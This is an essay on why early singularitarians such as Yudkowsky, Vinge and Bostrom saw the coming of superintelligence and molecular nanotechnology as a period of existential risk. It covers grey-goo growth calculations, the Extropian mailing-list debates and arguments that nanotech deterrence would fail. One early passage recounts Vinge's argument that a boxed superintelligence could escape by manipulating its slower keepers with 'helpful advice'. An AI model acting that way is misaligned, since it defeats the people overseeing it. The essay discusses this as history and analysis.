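# Why some early singularitarians thought the technological singularity would be a time of severe existential risk

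## Who the early singularitarians were and what they expected

Singularitarianism grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. Singularitarians hoped in particular for the technological singularity, which they usually called the Singularity. They meant by this the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and the upheaval they expected to follow. They became a recognisable group around 2000. Many knew one another from an internet mailing list, and from July 2000 they had an organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which set out to bring the Singularity about.

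Some of these people also thought that the Singularity, or the years just before it, might end human life. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute and was twenty at the start of 2000, held both views. He wrote in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that humanity's best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". A few paragraphs later, he considered the possibility that every superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) would inevitably exterminate humanity. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity" and thought people might still share it as a goal, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

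The early singularitarians thought the singularity might kill everyone, but they wanted it to come sooner. People who see that kind of danger in a technology usually want less of it, or want it later. The singularitarians' reasons depend on a few ideas, most of them older than the movement.

### The ideas they started from

The oldest argument came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), which most later writers date to 1965, began with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people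 can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

He attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage tend to omit both this condition and the paper's opening sentence. With both included, Good's view is close to the one some singularitarians held 35 years later. He thought the world was dangerous enough to need the machine, even though the machine was dangerous too. He later became much gloomier, and wrote in a 1998 biographical note that "survival" in his opening sentence should probably read "extinction", since international competition would keep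 people from stopping the machines. Hardly anyone saw that note before Barrat found it, so it can't have influenced the people described here.

Good argued that machines could design better machines, which could in turn design better ones, but his argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. Whether it would lead to an explosion depends on whether the designers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of each new improvement, and his argument doesn't show which would grow faster.

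The word "Singularity" reached the group mainly through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might arrive: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that do the same, people joined so closely to computers that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Soon afterwards, he wrote, "the human era will be ended". He mainly meant that humankind would lose its place at the centre of events, which is a weaker claim than extinction. He called extinction "one possibility", and perhaps not the scariest one, and asked readers to think about the ways people relate to animals.

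Vinge spent more effort on why nobody could prevent or contain the event:

- Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids the work only makes sure that someone else gets there first.
- Locking the machine up fails because of its speed. Imagine that you are confined to a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time you would surely find "helpful advice" to give them that happened to set you free.
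- Building rules into the machine fails because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a machine without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous model.

The first of these matters most, since the third also depends on it, and it is a claim about how governments and firms behave. Vinge gave no example of a technology that states had seriously tried and failed to stop. He was also less certain than his abstract suggests. He wrote that if single neurons do far more computation than most researchers believed, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude, and the Singularity might never come. He did not call for haste either, and admitted that he would sometimes rather view the Singularity from a thousand years away than from twenty.

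The group's other great fear was molecular nanotechnology, which could be dangerous without any new kind of mind. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed it in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) as a way to build objects, including machines, by placing molecules under precise mechanical control. The work would be done by assemblers, very small machines that bond atoms into chosen patterns and could, in a phrase quoted in GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". An assembler could presumably build another assembler. A machine that copies itself from the materials around it is called a replicator, and Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" of this kind could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This scenario is known as grey goo. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*,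 by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reprints the warning and also uses a more exact name, global ecophagy, meaning the eating of the biosphere. The singularitarians of 2000 were still reasoning from Drexler's 1986 account. In 2004 he argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004).

Such dangers got a common name only when the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, it would also be an existential disaster if humanity survived forever but never developed beyond its present level. Anyone who accepts the definition therefore can't assume that halting development is safe, and Bostrom listed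 "technological arrest" among the possible existential disasters.

Bostrom also used "risk" in a subjective sense. Before the first atomic bomb went off, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom considered it an existential risk because the people involved could not yet rule it out. The singularitarians may likewise have been reasonable to fear something that later turned out to be harmless. They may also have been right about a danger, but for poor reasons.

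### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

Most of the early discussion took place among the Extropians, a largely libertarian transhumanist movement founded in California, whose mailing list started in 1991. That year, one member, Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity.

Yudkowsky quoted an older definition of "singularitarian", added that it "was not mine", and replaced it with a stricter one: someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and who works to that end". By his rough estimate, someone who helps when a chance comes along meets 25% of the work requirement, someone who looks for chances meets 50%, and someone who makes plans and creates chances meets 80%.

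He called this requirement Activism, one of four principles he treated as part of the definition. The Singularity principle concerns what a person believes about the event, and he accepted a wide range of beliefs, from very fast economic growth to the conversion of the planet's mass into computers. Ultratechnology requires that the event be natural and that people cause it by technical means. A believer who hoped to bring on a religious Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist instead. Globalism requires a singularitarian to want the Singularity for everybody and to be willing to share whatever fate most of humanity meets. This excludes anyone who expects the first person uploaded into a computer to take everything and intends to be that person.

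Under the principle of globalism, Yudkowsky wrote, someone could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity and still be a singularitarian, as long as they believed it would exterminate them too. Singularitarians therefore didn't have to be optimistic or afraid. Yudkowsky placed the argument that a fast Singularity is the best hope of survival in a second set of principles, the "descriptive" ones, which he presented as majority opinions that any member could reject.

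The *Principles* are dated 1 January 2000, but the version in circulation is a revision from April 2001. In it, Yudkowsky mentions the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI, his name for an AI designed so that its goals are, and remain, good for people. Both came after the first version. The text is therefore good evidence of what he thought in early 2001, but weaker evidence for the months before the institute existed, when his opinions were changing quickly.

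The wider circle was small and its members read one another's drafts, so when several of them express the same worry, their agreement is not independent evidence for it. Bostrom presented an early version of his paper in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found to prepare for nanotechnology. The people he thanked for comments included Brian Atkins, one of the Singularity Institute's founders; Robert Freitas, who had calculated how fast replicators could consume the biosphere; and Mark Gubrud, who had written on nanotechnology and war. He also mentioned discussions with Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had proposed in 2000 that researchers give up the most dangerous of these technologies.

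### Why they pictured the danger as a period

Several of these writers expected the time of severe existential risk to have a beginning and an end. Bostrom gave the clearest account. He judged that a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a reliable defence against one, which would have to be something like an immune system for the whole planet. The weapon would therefore probably exist first, leaving a "period of vulnerability" until the defence was in place. During that period, the technology would have to be kept from every government, group or individual willing to use it. That would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons, because replicators need neither rare isotopes nor large factories that an inspector could find.

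On this view, the length of the interval matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 5% chance (an invented figure) in each year of the interval that somebody releases a replicator that nothing can stop. The chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over ten years, but only about 10% over two. Shortening the interval therefore reduces the risk even if people become no wiser or more peaceful.

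Bostrom argued that superintelligence would speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them. Developing nanotechnology first would do little good, because it would not make superintelligence safer. He allowed for one main exception, if it turned out to matter that superintelligence came from copying human brains into computers. He also wrote that people would have to face the risk from superintelligence at some point in any case.

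Yudkowsky made a similar argument about war rather than a lone madman. "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence," he wrote. He argued that people could choose only which came first, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also expected people's reactions to make the run-up to the Singularity dangerous. Once programmers were openly discussing how to start it, he thought, everyone on the planet who took the Singularity seriously would try to do something about it, and the result would be "a madhouse".

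The contradiction mostly goes away because these writers thought a world without the Singularity was dangerous too. They believed that once the weapons could be built, every year of waiting carried its own risk, whereas superintelligence was a single gamble that somebody would take sooner or later. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the odds of the gamble stay much the same whenever people take it. If ten more years of study would make a superintelligence much safer, then hurrying trades one risk for another, and the case for speed depends on how large each risk is. Yudkowsky replied that delay would leave the basic options unchanged, that many people now living would die of old age in the meantime, and that the coercion needed to enforce a delay would drive the work into secrecy, probably under rogue states or terrorists. His last point is serious, but his first restates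 the assumption that waiting would not improve the odds.

Many people who looked forward to the Singularity did not share this fear, or feared something else. Yudkowsky mentioned transhumanists who held the reverse of his view, seeing nanotechnology as the key to the future and AI as something that would inevitably exterminate humanity. He also recalled once being sure that a superintelligent being would be supremely ethical. Vinge did not describe a long period of danger. He imagined a change that might take a month or two, or a day or two, and thought the world afterward would be too strange for ordinary judgements of good and evil. Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book popularized the idea, called the coming epoch neither utopian nor dystopian. The Singularity Institute later declined to predict either result, reasoning that if the outcome were already fixed, there would be no point in trying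 to change it.

Most of the evidence for what the worried singularitarians believed, and why, comes from their own writing. It consists of calculations about machines that nobody has built, comparisons with nuclear weapons, arguments about how minds of unknown design would behave, and many scenarios, forecasts and plans. Much of it appeared on personal websites or on the Extropians' mailing list, whose subscribers had agreed to keep the early years private, so the public archives begin only around 1996. Yudkowsky is the most prominent author in the surviving material. He wrote the definition of "singularitarian", the list of principles and several of the plans, at length and with great confidence, while others posted only a paragraph. He denied having any authority over other singularitarians, and he later filed the *Principles* among his obsolete writings. His texts are the best source for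 the reasoning, but they are weak evidence of how many people accepted it.

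## Calculations of what self-replicating machines could do to the biosphere

Drexler's warning about replicators rests on how quickly they could multiply. In a passage of *Engines of Creation* that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, he estimated how long one machine would need to copy itself. Each assembler arm would take about a million atoms and a simple onboard computer about 100 million, so he expected the whole machine to need fewer than 150 million, but he assumed a billion to leave a margin. Because a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second, he supposed that the machine could place a million atoms a second. It would then finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is close to what a bacterium needs under good conditions.

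One such machine in a bottle of suitable chemicals would become two after 1,000 seconds, four after 2,000 seconds, and 2ⁿ after n rounds of copying. After ten hours, or 36 rounds, there would be 2³⁶ machines, which is about 68.7 billion. If only the first machine made copies, it would have made just 36 in that time.

Those 68 billion machines would weigh less than two milligrams if their atoms were, on average, about as heavy as nitrogen. They would weigh a tonne after 65 doublings, or roughly 18 hours, and as much as the Earth after 138 doublings, or 38 hours. Drexler gave these times as less than a day and less than two days. Half of the final mass appears in the last 17 minutes. The number of machines at the start makes little difference, since beginning with a million of them saves only 20 doublings, or five and a half hours.

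Drexler did not believe that this could happen in a bottle, and added that the chemicals would run out long before. The same sum gives an equally absurd answer for ordinary life. A bacterium that weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kg and divides every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in about 44 hours. Bacteria have been dividing for billions of years without doing so, because they run short of food, poison their surroundings and get eaten. A replicator would meet limits too, and the doubling sum has no place for them:

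- Raw materials. The machine needs particular elements, and it grows only as fast as it can collect the scarcest one.
- Energy and waste heat. Breaking and making chemical bonds takes energy, most of which ends up as heat that has to go somewhere.
- Transport. Machines in the middle of a growing mass have nothing left to consume, so only those at the edge multiply, and growth stops being exponential.
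- Errors. Suppose that a single misplaced atom ruins a machine of a billion atoms. With one error per billion placements, about 37% of copies work, and the population doubles every 37 minutes instead of every 17. With one error per hundred million, only about one copy in 22,000 works, and doubling takes around six months.

Real machines would tolerate some errors, so the last example is too strict. Still, a tenfold change in one unknown quantity can turn an emergency lasting hours into a nuisance lasting decades.

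### Freitas's limits

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to calculate most of the limits on what self-replicating machines could do to the biosphere. He worked at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, and wrote the paper within weeks of Bill Joy's article in *Wired*, which had made the danger widely known.

Freitas assumed machines made mostly of carbon in diamond-like structures. Biomass would be their natural target because it supplies both carbon and energy, while rock supplies little of either. Nanomachines would need at least 10⁵ watts per cubic metre to do much, and the natural radioactivity in rock yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre. Freitas put the carbon in all living things at 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg and the total biomass at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. Life is about 23% carbon by weight, so at most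 23% of the biomass could become machines.

For the fastest possible growth he used the standard exponential formula:

M = M₀ · e^(t/τ)

Here M₀ is the starting mass, M the mass after time t, and τ the time a machine needs to build its own mass. The smallest machine he could imagine doing the job has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. He estimated that with two of Drexler's arms, it would need at least about 100 seconds per copy. Growing from one machine to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg takes about 76 τ, or 7,600 seconds, which is a little over two hours. If each machine has to be complete before it starts copying itself, the time is closer to three hours. He also considered a copying time of one second, which would let the machines destroy the biosphere in 76 seconds, but thought it probably unachievable because arms moving that fast would overheat and break down.

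The first limit he considered was distance. Airborne machines drift at about the speed of the wind, say 10 metres a second, so they would need about a month to cover the globe from a single starting point. Someone who scattered them at 10,000 evenly spaced places would cut this to six hours, and a million places would cut it to 40 minutes. Distance would therefore slow the spread from a laboratory accident, which starts in one place, but would do little to slow an attacker with aircraft.

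Shortages of some elements would slow the machines further. The designs available in 2000 contained 4–8% sulphur by weight, while the human body contains about 0.2%, so a machine might take up to 41 times longer to make each copy because it would have to collect enough sulphur. Better designs could presumably use less. Oxygen would not run short, since burning a mass of sugar equal to the whole biosphere would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the air.

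### Heat, speed and detection

Freitas thought that waste heat was the strictest limit. The Earth already absorbs about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates it back to space. If replicators add heat, the surface warms until it radiates the extra amount as well. A hot surface radiates much more than a cool one, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a faster conversion of the biosphere means a hotter Earth. He wrote this as a minimum time for the last doubling, when the machines consume the remaining half of the biosphere:

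t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

E is the heat the machines release, R is the Earth's radius, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, and P is the sunlight. ε is the surface's emissivity, which he took as 0.97, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. He calculated E as 5 × 10²³ joules by multiplying the mass of the biosphere by 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, Drexler's estimate of the heat released by building carbon-rich products without special effort to save energy.

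The formula gives a temperature of 281 K for the Earth without replicators. At 285 K, about four degrees warmer, the Earth can radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more, and the last doubling takes about 20 months (5 × 10⁷ seconds). Freitas chose four degrees because he considered it close to the warming that climate monitoring would detect immediately. The table shows how the time changes with temperature and with the heat per kilogram.

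| Surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Water boils at 373 K, which would cause problems for replicators that depend on dissolved chemicals. Sugar caramelises somewhat above that temperature, and wood and paper catch fire at around 500 K, so the machines would be burning the material they feed on.

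Freitas concluded from this that fast replicators would heat the planet enough for people to notice, while slower ones could avoid this but would give people more time to find them by other means. Very slow replicators might not keep ahead of plant regrowth. He estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass every year just to do so.

In his case at 300 K, the descendants of one machine multiply freely until they weigh about 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, or 50 million tonnes. By his growth formula this takes under two hours, ignoring the time they need to spread. Heat then slows their growth, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months. The defenders therefore have a long period of warning, but for most of it they face tens of millions of tonnes of replicators on a planet that is becoming dangerously hot.

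The heat figure is probably too high. Freitas himself estimates that burning every living thing at once would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the amount he used in his formula. The rest of the energy would have to come mainly from sunlight, which warms the ground whether or not a machine captures it first. With 10²³ joules, four degrees of warming corresponds to a last doubling that takes about four months instead of 20. His argument still holds after this correction, but the margin of time is much smaller.

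### Replicators in the sea, the air and on rock

Freitas also considered replicators that would grow elsewhere before threatening life on land. The first, "gray plankton", would live on the seabed, feeding on methane trapped there in ice and on carbon dioxide dissolved in the water, and could move ashore once its population was large. Together these two sources hold more than ten times as much carbon as all living things. He calculated that the machines would warm the bottom water, and that instruments of the day could have detected the change once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes in total, when they would have used less than a billionth of the carbon available to them.

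"Gray dust" is more worrying. These machines would float in the air, build themselves almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and run on sunlight. Each would need a shield because ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds. Freitas found that the smallest workable machine would have a radius of about 275 nanometres and copy itself in about 2,750 seconds. Starting from one machine, the dust would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days, so people monitoring only the sun's brightness would have about three and a half hours' warning.

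Growth would slow at that point because the machines would shade one another, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Freitas proposed to catch the machines with a net of carbon fibres one nanometre thick, which tiny non-replicating robots would carry down through the atmosphere. He calculated that launching 88 kg of these robots from each of a million sites would be enough to sweep all the world's air in a day. He also hoped that sensitive dust counters would reveal the machines earlier than the dimming of sunlight would.

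"Gray lichen" machines would grow on rock, building themselves from silicon, aluminium and iron instead of carbon. Sunlight would limit them to making about 6 × 10⁷ kg of new machines a second over all the land on Earth, so they would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere. Regular sampling of soil and rock should detect them long before then.

A designer might also build replicators to destroy living things without turning them into machines. These replicators would multiply quietly, stop, and then attack together. Freitas thought that defenders had to catch them while they were still multiplying. He estimated that this would require about 10²¹ microscopic monitors, which between them would visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. The monitors would fill about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, a small fraction of the world's power.

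Near the end of the paper, he recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with non-biological machines that could forage and replicate on their own, though software simulations could continue. He also recommended satellite monitoring of the Earth's whole surface for unexplained infrared hot spots, and a long research programme on ways to detect and destroy replicators. He did not expect replicators to appear by chance, since a machine able to digest everything alive would take long and deliberate effort to design. He thought the nearer danger was a much simpler machine that lives on one uniform, energy-rich material. His example was a replicator that feeds on asphalt and tyre rubber, which every passing car would help to spread.

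### What the Extropians made of it

The paper reached the Extropians' mailing list in May 2000. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Hal Finney (2000), a programmer known for his work on encryption, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had relied on generalities, but rejected most of his conclusions. He pointed out that the 20-month figure describes replicators that try to eat the entire biosphere without anyone noticing. This is absurd, he argued, because people would notice the replicators long before their effect showed up in the global temperature.

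Finney's main objection was to the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Drexler had given that number for machines whose designers were not trying to save energy, but the designers of a replicator that has to stay hidden would try. Freitas had estimated that plants and other green organisms use about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, so he was assuming that nanotechnology would be less efficient than plants. Finney noted that at 10 MJ per kilogram, the seven-month scenario would take about three weeks. He also pointed out that Freitas assumed this inefficiency in the attackers while giving the defenders robots that could inspect every cell on the planet. Finney thought that such a defence would be among the last things nanotechnology could deliver, and that replicators could have destroyed the world many times over by then.

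Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, defended it in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury, 2000). He wrote that early nanotechnology would be less efficient than biology, which has had billions of years to improve. He also knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient, since saving energy generally means working slowly. He argued that any machine that outcompeted plants would change the colour and gases of the landscape, which existing instruments could detect. He thought it made little difference whether people had seven months or 20, because they could deploy stockpiled defences within weeks, and even 20 months would not save them if they had not taken the threat seriously.

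Finney's argument is stronger where safety is concerned, because showing that people would have time to respond requires assuming the best machine that physics allows, and 100 MJ per kilogram is the figure for a mediocre one. Bradbury gives good reasons to expect the first replicators to be mediocre, but little reason to expect the same of later ones.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, found the same weakness in Freitas's calculation for airborne dust, which assumed that one broken bond disables a machine. That assumption is cautious for proving that nanomachines can work, but not for setting an upper limit on how fast they multiply. A sturdier machine needs a thinner shield, so it can be smaller and copy itself sooner. Yudkowsky wanted to see the numbers for machines that survive 1,000 or 10,000 broken bonds. In Freitas's equation, 10,000 broken bonds gives a radius of about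 170 nanometres and cuts the warning time from three and a half hours to a little over two. The objection is correct, but it changes the result much less than Finney's does.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could calculate the outcome of a contest between designers. He wrote that people cannot fully secure their own computers, even though they can inspect every byte of memory, so he saw little reason to trust a defence against hostile machines in the physical world. He added that ordinary weapons made with nanotechnology would arrive before any replicator could threaten the biosphere.

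### Whether anyone could build one

Everyone in that exchange assumed that such a replicator was possible. The best-known critic of the idea was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he made two objections to assemblers. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control all the atoms around the place where the bond forms, and the manipulators needed to do this would not fit there because they are made of atoms themselves. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, that an atom bonded to a manipulator might not come off at the right moment.

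Drexler, Freitas and several colleagues replied that no one had proposed a separate finger for every atom. They said an assembler would hold a reactive molecule in the right position and let it react through ordinary chemistry. As proof that molecular machines can build things precisely, they pointed to enzymes and to the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell by following coded instructions.

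Drexler and Smalley argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said that they work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystal. He argued that an assembler that used them would have the same limits, and that Drexler needed to explain what chemistry an assembler would use without them. Drexler answered that it would position reactive molecules mechanically, without enzymes or a surrounding liquid. Neither could cite an experiment that settled the matter. Smalley disputed that a tough, diamond-like machine that could outcompete bacteria was possible, but his objections do not rule out replicators that work in water with proteins, as bacteria do.

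Official reviews treated the danger as less serious than the Extropians or the newspapers did. The then Prince of Wales had called for an investigation of the risks of nanotechnology, and grey goo featured heavily in the press coverage. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a joint report with the Royal Academy of Engineering, concluded that self-replicating machines were too far in the future to concern regulators. It instead called for urgent research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, which industry was already making.

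For its report *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council had to judge whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules find their own places without an arm to put them there, could manufacture materials and devices. It held a workshop of experts on the question in February 2005. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee found self-assembly feasible for simple products, but nobody had demonstrated it for complex ones, because errors become more likely as complexity grows. The committee also concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of the more ambitious systems Drexler had proposed, which are the quantities on which Freitas and Finney had disagreed.

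In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler abandoned free-roaming replicators. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that a desktop-sized factory would be better for manufacturing. Its machines would stay in fixed places and pass parts along conveyors, and people would have to supply prepared chemicals, power and instructions. Such a factory could still make the parts of another factory, so production could grow exponentially, but none of its machines could feed on grass. A runaway replicator would need many abilities that are useless for manufacturing, and someone would have to add them on purpose. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that fear of such machines had drawn attention away from more serious questions, including competition between states.

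This removes most of the reason to fear an accident, whether or not Smalley was right, but it does not rule out malicious use. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle still held that defences against replicators should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Joy had objected that a planetary shield against replicators would itself be extremely dangerous, since it might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect.

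As of 2026, no laboratory is known to have built an assembler, let alone a replicator that could live in the wild. Researchers do have some of the relevant techniques. Since 1989 they have been able to move single atoms across a surface with the tip of a scanning microscope, though slowly and under carefully controlled conditions. They can also fold DNA into chosen shapes. In 2017 chemists in Manchester described a molecular machine that can make any one of four products, depending on the signals they give it. All of these depend on people to supply prepared materials, and none comes close to the general-purpose machine that Drexler described in 1986.

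A more pressing warning about replicators now comes from biology. The proteins of known living things consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks, and their DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. In December 2024, in *Science*, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, in which this handedness is reversed. Immune systems, viruses and microscopic predators recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to recognise a mirror-image cell. The group, which included scientists who had worked towards such cells, thought that building one was probably at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop. If little in nature killed it, a mirror bacterium could spread while growing at an ordinary pace, without copying itself in 100 seconds or digesting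 everything alive. Freitas's heat limit would then offer no protection.

The firmest parts of Freitas's work concern quantities that no designer can change: how much carbon there is, how much sunlight arrives, and how much heat the Earth can radiate at a given temperature. He could use these to show that any replicator that consumed the biosphere quickly would have to either heat it or waste very little energy. The figures of 100 seconds per copy and 100 MJ per kilogram are guesses about engineering, which better physics would not settle. Such calculations also could not give the probability that somebody can build the machine, or would want to. For that, the people who feared replicators relied on Drexler's designs and on their own opinions of how governments and individuals behave.

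## Why they feared war with nanotechnology more than an accident

In November 1999 Spike Jones, a subscriber to the Extropians' list, asked Yudkowsky whether his theory was that nanotechnology would get out of control and everyone would die of grey goo. Yudkowsky replied that he was worried about nanowar, the list's word for large-scale war fought with molecular nanotechnology. He was not worried about grey goo, because any half-sane designer should be able to avoid it.

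*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which proposed building a self-improving AI before other technologies destroyed the world, called nanowar "far more likely, and far more deadly" than grey goo. Nanowar seems more likely because governments want better weapons, while almost nobody would want to build a machine that eats everything. Yudkowsky had also begun reading about the two world wars, which he told Jones had convinced him that people would develop such weapons and then use them.

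He thought war would be more deadly because a weapon has people working to improve it. A runaway replicator has whatever abilities its designers gave it, and defenders who find a weakness can keep exploiting it. The designers of a weapon study the defences and look for a way past them. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, estimated when various inventions would follow the first assembler:

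| Time after the first assembler | What he expected |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Replicating weapons ("military attack goo") |
| 6 months | Spaceships |
| 1 year | Shields against accidental grey goo |
| 2 years | A working colony on the Moon |
| 4 years | Uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer |

On these figures, people would live with replicating weapons for nine months before they had protection even against an accident. He expected they would never have a shield against the weapons. He gave no calculation for the dates, but elsewhere he explained why there would be no shield. In January 1999 he had suggested that nanomachines could build fusion bombs without much uranium, and in 2002 he wrote that a shield would have to stop those bombs as well as the machines that made them.

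### Why deterrence might fail

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, and the usual explanation is mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Each could still destroy the other after suffering a surprise attack, so neither could gain by attacking first. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lack them. He had named several differences in a short post of 5 January 1999, in which he concluded that "MAD won't work". With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

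1. A country can develop nanotechnological weapons with less visible preparation than nuclear weapons need, so its rivals get little warning.
2. Whoever strikes first has a large advantage, because the attack may destroy the other side's means of striking back.
3. The attacker has more to gain. A nuclear war leaves the winner with ruins, but a nanotechnological attack might disarm an enemy and leave its land and cities usable.
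4. Neither side can tell how strong the other is, because the weapons are new, untested and easy to hide, and their number can change within days.
5. Deterrence works only if each side is sure that an attack would bring its own destruction. Under the first four conditions, neither side can be sure.
6. Countries that see this coming may attack while they still can, with nuclear weapons if those are all they have.

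The fourth premise comes from Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Yudkowsky considered his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* the only "halfway sane analysis" of the subject. Gubrud was mainly concerned with how many ordinary weapons a self-replicating industry could produce, and how quickly. He had little interest in exotic weapons. He thought a germ programmed to kill people with certain genes was possible, but would endanger its makers and be useless against an enemy whose machines did the fighting.

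Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing would make both arms races and crises unstable, two ideas he took from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a country gains a real advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis is unstable if it gains one by moving first, for instance by attacking.

The arms race would be unstable because production grows by doubling. Gubrud supposed that mature replicators might copy themselves in 15 minutes, so a country could go from almost nothing to the limit of its raw materials in about a day. A country that started an hour late would be four doublings behind and outnumbered 16 to one. If both countries had equal resources, the lead would be brief, because the latecomer would reach the same limit an hour after the leader. The leader would therefore have a strong reason to attack during that hour.

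In a crisis, trouble would start at sea and in space, where no border separates the two sides. During the Cold War, submarines made deterrence safer because no enemy could find them all. Gubrud expected that swarms of tiny sensors would find anything as large as a missile submarine. Small fighting machines from both sides would fill the oceans and the space around the Earth, each within reach of an enemy. If one side's machines all struck at once, many of their targets would be destroyed before a warning could reach them, even at the speed of light. As the number of machines grew, the distances between them would shrink, leaving less time to react.

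He also described how nanotechnology could make existing nuclear weapons less effective. Machines could dig deep shelters for whole populations, and factories could make cheap interceptors in almost any number. Devices the size of insects could secretly enter another country and disable its missiles. Countries have traditionally tolerated spying in peacetime, so nobody would know whether finding such devices meant that a war had begun.

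In March 2000 another subscriber asked why mutual assured destruction would not work for nanotechnology as it had for nuclear weapons. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, answered that it works with two or three rational sides who care more about surviving than killing one another, but fails if there are many sides, some are irrational, or nobody can tell where an attack came from. He was less worried about the United States and Russia than about some future group of fanatics, which he called the Knights of the Oppressed Earth.

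The table compares the two kinds of weapon. The right-hand column lists what these writers expected, and nobody has built anything that could confirm it.

| | Nuclear weapons | Weapons made with nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Mostly common elements |
| Time to multiply an arsenal | Years | Perhaps a day |
| Can a country hide the means to strike back? | Yes, in submarines | Perhaps not |
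| Can the victim tell who attacked? | Usually, from the missile's path | Perhaps not |
| What the attacker can gain | Very little | A disarmed but intact enemy |
| Likely owners | A few states | Many states, perhaps small groups |

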